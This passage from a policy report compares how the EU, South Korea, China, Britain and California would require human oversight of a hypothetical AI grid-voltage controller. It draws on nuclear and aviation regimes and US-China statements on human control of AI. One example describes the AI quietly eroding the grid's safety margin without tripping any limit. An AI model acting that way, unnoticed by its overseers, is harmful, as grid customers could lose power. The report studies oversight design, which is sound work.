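Galisai suggests that general standards define the process and the evidence, while sector profiles set thresholds and pass marks. This division suits infrastructure well because grid engineers know how quickly an overload develops and AI specialists usually do not. Portail Qualité lists a planned report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but no equivalent for power or water.

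The timetable leaves little time for such profiles. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would reach the Journal in summer 2027, a few months before the high-risk rules apply. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own guideline on human oversight for companies to use until the standard is ready. If other countries do the same, suppliers may have to adjust to several national interpretations before they get a common one.

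### How one country accepts another's assessment

Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell its dosing controller in Germany. If Germany recognised Korean laboratories, one of them could test the controller against EU rules and spare the company a second test. The EU's traditional mutual recognition agreements work this way and leave each side's rules unchanged. Germany could go further and accept a certificate based on Korean rules, but only if it believed those rules gave enough protection.

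The AI Act allows approved assessors to be based outside the EU if their country has an agreement with the EU. But providers of AI for power and water generally assess their own systems, so there is usually no independent certificate to recognise. A German authority could accept a Korean test report as evidence, but a company's declaration that it complies gives the authority much less to rely on.

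Nuclear power and aviation both have international systems for checking how countries meet common rules. They work quite differently.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, relies on peer review. At least every three years, each party reports on how it keeps its civil nuclear power plants safe. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting. Unlike most AI texts, the treaty covers staff training and requires parties to take account of the capabilities and limits of human performance throughout a plant's life.

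Peer review makes a regulator explain its decisions to people who understand the subject, and lets it learn from their mistakes. But the discussions are confidential, and the treaty provides no inspectors or fines. A good review also does not oblige one country to accept another's reactor design or its operators' licences. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed stricter treaty obligations that would have extended to older plants. The parties could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

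Aviation has mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences for international flights if they were issued under rules that meet common minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets these standards and audits national authorities. For new aircraft designs, authorities often have separate agreements that let them rely on each other's work and examine only selected points.

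ICAO cannot fine a country or ground its airlines, but other countries can restrict those airlines. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe, and the United States stops airlines from adding services if their home regulator falls below ICAO's standards. Airlines can therefore lose business if their government neglects its regulator.

Mutual recognition can spread one regulator's mistake to others. Airlines around the world flew the Boeing 737 MAX after American regulators approved a design whose hidden automation contributed to two crashes. In March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and EASA later reviewed the design itself before letting the aircraft fly again. Recognition meant most authorities didn't have to repeat the whole assessment, but it worked only as long as they trusted the original assessment and could withdraw their acceptance.

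| | Nuclear peer review | Aviation recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Broad duties | Detailed minimum standards |
| What other countries do | Question the report | Accept the certificate or licence |
| Pressure to comply | Criticism from other regulators | Possible loss of access to foreign markets |
| Main weakness | Nobody has to act on the criticism | A bad assessment can spread |

### What countries could recognise for AI in infrastructure

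No comparable system exists for human oversight of AI in infrastructure. The closest equivalent is certification of how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and national accreditation bodies already have agreements to accept one another's work. According to Portail Qualité, international and European frameworks for assessing AI are also under development. But even if every country accepted a company's management certificate, it would not show that an operator can take over a chlorine pump in time.

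The aviation model is also harder to apply to infrastructure that doesn't cross borders. Countries can refuse entry to a foreign aircraft, but they have no similar power over a waterworks abroad. Their regulators have more influence over a shared power grid, where a mistake in one country can cut off customers in another, and over foreign suppliers that want to sell controllers in their markets.

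Mutual recognition could start modestly, with the product. In the waterworks example, the supplier could measure the one minute its controller needs to hand over, and an accredited laboratory could confirm the result for several countries. The other 12 minutes depend on the plant's sensors, valves and staff. A visit from experienced foreign engineers would be more useful than a certificate for assessing these, because the engineers could watch the night shift try to take over.

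## One system under several sets of rules, and whether the principle can survive

Even if countries accepted one another's tests, a utility's duties would still depend on where it operated. An invented case shows how much those duties could vary.

Suppose a company runs a regional high-voltage grid. Every five minutes, an AI system reads the voltage at ten substations and sends new settings to the transformers, generators and reactors. Nobody approves the changes, but operators can see them and can switch the AI off, after which conventional local controllers take over. The grid also has a protection system that works independently of the AI. Its relays disconnect a line or power station when the voltage there crosses a fixed limit.

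### What five sets of rules would require

In the EU, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on how the supplier describes it. If the manual presents the AI as a way to reduce energy losses, the system looks like an optimisation tool, which the European Commission would leave outside the high-risk category. If the manual says the AI keeps voltage within safe limits, the system looks like a safety component.

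The Commission's examples mostly favour the stricter reading. One of its six safety functions covers AI that limits harm by controlling and adjusting part of the infrastructure, which nearly describes this controller. The draft guidelines also treat AI that only supports decisions about grid stability as high-risk. They class one traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a fault could cause gridlock and delay ambulances, as a citywide blackout easily could.

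The relays could reverse this conclusion, because the draft takes independent backups into account. The supplier could argue that the AI is not a safety component because the relays protect the equipment. But the relays do this by disconnecting the equipment, which may leave customers without power.

Suppose the AI is set to save energy. Less is wasted at higher voltage, so it runs the grid at 418 kilovolts instead of the 405 that operators used to choose. Power stations disconnect at 425. A disturbance that adds 10 kilovolts would have been harmless at 405, but from 418 it takes the voltage to 428 and the first stations disconnect. They stop absorbing reactive power, as happened in Spain, and the voltage rises further, even though every relay has worked as designed and none of the AI's settings crossed a limit.

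Under the Commission's reading, a member state must also have designated the grid company as a critical entity. The draft says that high-risk classification has a uniform effect throughout the EU. But national governments make the designations, so the same controller could be high-risk at one small company and not at a similar one across the border.

If the controller is high-risk under the AI Act, the supplier will have to design it so that operators can understand, override and stop it, and the grid company will have to assign competent people to oversee it. If it is not high-risk, EU grid rules still require certified staff in a transmission company's control room, but the Act does not require the supplier to design the controller so that they can oversee it. No one has to approve each change in either case.

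South Korea's AI Basic Act lists energy supply as a high-impact area, and a badly wrong voltage setting could black out a city, so the controller would probably count as high-impact AI. The relays would be one factor in assessing the risk. The supplier would have to provide for human supervision, perhaps with an emergency stop, but the grid company might count only as a user, with no duty to have anyone ready to press it.

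In China, the authorities would very probably designate the grid as critical information infrastructure. The head of the company would be responsible for the grid's security, and staff would have to test it every year. No general AI rule would require anyone to watch the voltage settings.

Great Britain would rely on its energy regulator and general safety law. The company would have to take reasonably practicable precautions, and could cite the relays and the operators' override as evidence that it had done so.

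By contrast, California's SB 833 would have required a state agency running the grid to have a person approve every plan or action before the AI carried it out, with or without relays. One person could manage this if the agency treated each five-minute round as one plan and a review took three minutes, since approvals would take up 36 minutes of every hour. If each substation's settings needed a separate review, the agency would need at least six people.

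However, the settings would be three minutes out of date by the time they took effect. The agency's oversight staff could well have called this "substantially disruptive" and used the bill's exception. They would then have had to monitor the controller in real time and review its actions periodically.

| | Does it cover the controller? | Must someone approve each change? | What difference do the relays make? |
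|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably high-risk without the relays, if the company is a designated critical entity | No | They may take it out of the high-risk category |
| South Korea | Probably, as high-impact AI | No | They are one consideration in assessing the risk |
| China | Security rules cover it if the grid is designated | No | They do not remove the security duties |
| Great Britain | General safety and energy rules cover it | No | They count as a precaution |
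| California's failed bill | Only if a state agency runs it | Yes, unless this is substantially disruptive | None |

An EU supplier might therefore avoid the duty to design for human oversight because the grid has relays, while California would still have required every approval despite them. Neither treatment is quite right, because a backup reduces what an overseer has to prevent, but only for the harms it can stop. The relays can protect a transformer from damage, so nobody needs to approve every setting for that purpose. But they cannot stop the AI from using up the grid's safety margin, so someone should check the trend every few hours and have the authority to change the limits.

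### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

Two rules can demand different things without conflicting, as long as some arrangement satisfies both. This is true of the rules in the voltage case. A company could give operators the abilities that the EU requires for high-risk AI, publish a supervisor's name as South Korea requires, test security every year as China requires, and have someone approve each round as the Californian bill would require. These precautions would also help it meet Britain's general duty.

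No jurisdiction is the strictest on every point, so the company would have to combine the strictest parts of each law, which would be expensive and might be no safer. A reviewer who wrongly blocked 1% of good proposals, the hypothetical rate from the earlier example, would stop nearly three sound voltage changes a day. After a few months of 288 approvals a day, the reviewer might also stop looking closely. A supplier would do better to sell one controller with an approval step that each customer can turn on or off.

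Most utilities would never need the full combination of rules, because a control room is usually in one country and its staff answer to one government. A conflict becomes more likely when two governments have authority over the same equipment, such as a power line that crosses their border or a controller that a foreign supplier runs from its own data centre.

Suppose the supplier's government requires the supplier to be able to halt any AI system that becomes dangerous, while the grid company's government lets only certified local operators shut down grid controls. A design could satisfy both laws by giving the supplier a command that stops the AI from sending new settings and letting the operators decide what the equipment does next. But if the grid company's government banned foreign companies from interfering with the AI at all, no design could satisfy both laws.

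Operating data could cause a similar conflict. An inspector in the supplier's country might need the controller's logs to find out why it failed. The grid company's government might forbid exporting the logs, because an attacker could use them to identify the most important substations. The inspector could travel to the control room and read the logs there, unless the law in the supplier's country required a copy.

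Both examples are hypothetical, but a government has already restricted access to AI across borders. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use in response, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). By mid-July, the US government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos to approved US users.

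The order was an export control rather than an oversight rule, and a voltage controller is unlikely to use a general-purpose language model. But a foreign utility whose agents ran on Fable could have lost them because of a US government decision, regardless of who held the stop control under its own country's law. CISA recommends a fallback that works without the supplier, which would protect the utility in such a case.

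Companies can deal with most differences between national rules themselves, by configuring the product or hiring more staff. Only governments can resolve a true conflict, and they have to agree on specifics to do it, such as who may stop the AI and who may read its logs. A general agreement that people should stay in control does not settle either question.

### What rivals have been able to agree on

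The general principle may still be useful because rival governments can accept it. The best precedent is the November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

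The statement was a single sentence, and it followed some preparation. The two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI and held talks in Geneva that May. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the talks as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the Lima statement was not a formal agreement. Each country thought it wise to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, and neither made this conditional on the other doing the same. The two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander think this approach might be a model for other understandings on AI.

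MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to regularly exchange methods for testing AI and reducing its risks, without bargaining over concessions. Their suggested topics include mistaken AI recommendations that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They do not want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, instead wants agreements that would constrain AI in both countries, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines might be possible later, once the two sides have built some trust.

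A United Nations vote a year later showed how little the two governments had committed to. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, gives their reasons. The United States, Britain and France said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia, which also voted against, thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

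The votes do not necessarily contradict the Lima statement, which concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers the whole system behind that decision, including monitoring, planning and communications. A country could honour the statement by leaving the decision to its president, even if AI produced the warning of an attack. RSIS warns of over-reliance on AI in such systems, the same automation bias that can affect control-room operators.

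The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that affirm human control. Published policies would give other countries something to examine, which the Lima statement does not.

The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The US delegation objected that the text could lead towards a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

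Even so, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a wider understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

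Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version leaves out smaller operations and decisions made after an operation has begun.

The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (China Military, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a military commitment. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

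The precedent therefore partly supports a loosely worded principle. The United States and China have continued to endorse human control under two American presidents, despite fierce competition. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A detailed agreement might not have survived such a move.

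But nuclear weapons are an unusually easy case. Their use is a rare, irreversible decision that leaders already want to keep for themselves, so the statement did not require either country to change its behaviour. The voltage controller makes about 105,000 rounds of changes a year, and in many countries a private company would run it. To apply the principle to the controller, a government has to impose duties on companies and decide which of those changes matter.

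Rivals may also attack each other's infrastructure. The White House readout of the nuclear statement also records Biden's concern about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure. Two governments can each promise to control their own weapons without revealing anything about them, but they would find it much harder to share grid data or let a supplier from the other country hold a stop control.

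Countries that favour human oversight can also disagree about where to discuss it. In November 2026, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected, although the EU has one of the most detailed laws on human oversight.

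### Whether the principle is empty

A critic could reply that rivals accept the principle only because it permits almost anything. In the voltage case, one company might have a person approve every round, another might have an operator watch six grids at once, and a third might read the logs once a week. All three could claim that people control the AI, but the third could discover a dangerous trend days too late.

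RSIS says governments still have to settle what human control of nuclear systems means, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when so much is secret. Judging by Ben Green's argument about government algorithms, a vague principle may be worse than none because it can make a poorly supervised system look safe.

Even loosely worded, the principle rules out an AI system that nobody can stop or correct. SB 833's exception would have allowed such a system and Montana's law still does, so critics can cite the principle as a reason to call both texts inadequate.

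RSIS suggests that nuclear powers opposed the 2025 resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their behaviour. If so, their opposition is another reason to think that such wording matters.

This argument works better for the resolution than for the Lima statement. The resolution covered entire command systems and asked for published policies, and the United States and China did not support it. They had readily affirmed the Lima statement, a single sentence that required neither. This suggests that governments resist the principle once it is specific enough to constrain them, though it has to be that specific to be useful in a control room.

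The principle can therefore help start negotiations and identify the worst laws, but it cannot show whether a particular grid is safe. An inspector who knows only that people must remain in control cannot tell whether a person must approve every round or only check the logs once a week.

### Testing the return to a safe state instead

Governments could replace the principle with a requirement for a tested ability to return to a safe state, which engineers can measure. CISA's advice on fallbacks and the annual test in Montana's original bill both resemble this approach, although neither would have replaced human oversight.

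Engineers could run a version of the chlorine-pump test on the voltage controller by making the AI fail in a simulator and timing how long the local controllers take to return the voltage to its normal range. The time limit should be based on how the grid behaves, and for a voltage rise like Spain's it would have to be under a minute.

An operator would often miss this limit, so the test would show that the plant needs an automatic handover. A rule that only required a stop button would not reveal that need. The test would also be a more sensible way to assess the relays than the EU's draft guidelines or the Californian bill, because engineers would test the AI, the local controllers and the relays together, and the relays would count only as far as they kept the power on.

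Such a test could also suit rival countries better than a shared law would. American and Chinese engineers could exchange test procedures and try them on their own grids without revealing any operating data. This would fit the kind of technical exchange MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Each government could still decide who is responsible for the grid and how to punish failures.

However, a fallback helps only if something triggers it. In the example where the AI gradually raises the voltage to 418 kilovolts, every reading stays within the limits, so an automatic fallback would never start. Engineers could add a limit for this problem once they thought of it. Until then, the grid depends on a person noticing that the safety margin is shrinking and asking why.

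Testing also cannot settle who should bear the harm when some harm is unavoidable. If the only way to keep the grid running is to cut off one district, the AI might choose the district where an outage would do the least harm, and the grid would return to a safe state as planned. Residents could still reasonably ask who decided that they should lose power. Someone has to set these priorities in advance and be accountable for them.

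Some actions also have no safe state to return to. Operators can reverse a voltage setting within minutes, but they cannot put back water released from a dam, and switching off the AI will not recall a launched nuclear missile. Prior approval still makes sense for actions that cannot be reversed.

A tested fallback is therefore a good replacement for human approval of every voltage change, but not for human oversight as a whole. The grid company would still need people to set the limits, watch for slow changes that the limits miss, and approve the few actions that it cannot undo. A regulator could ask the company to name those people and show the results of its latest fallback test. That would demand more than the shared principle does but still leave each country free to choose its own laws and penalties.
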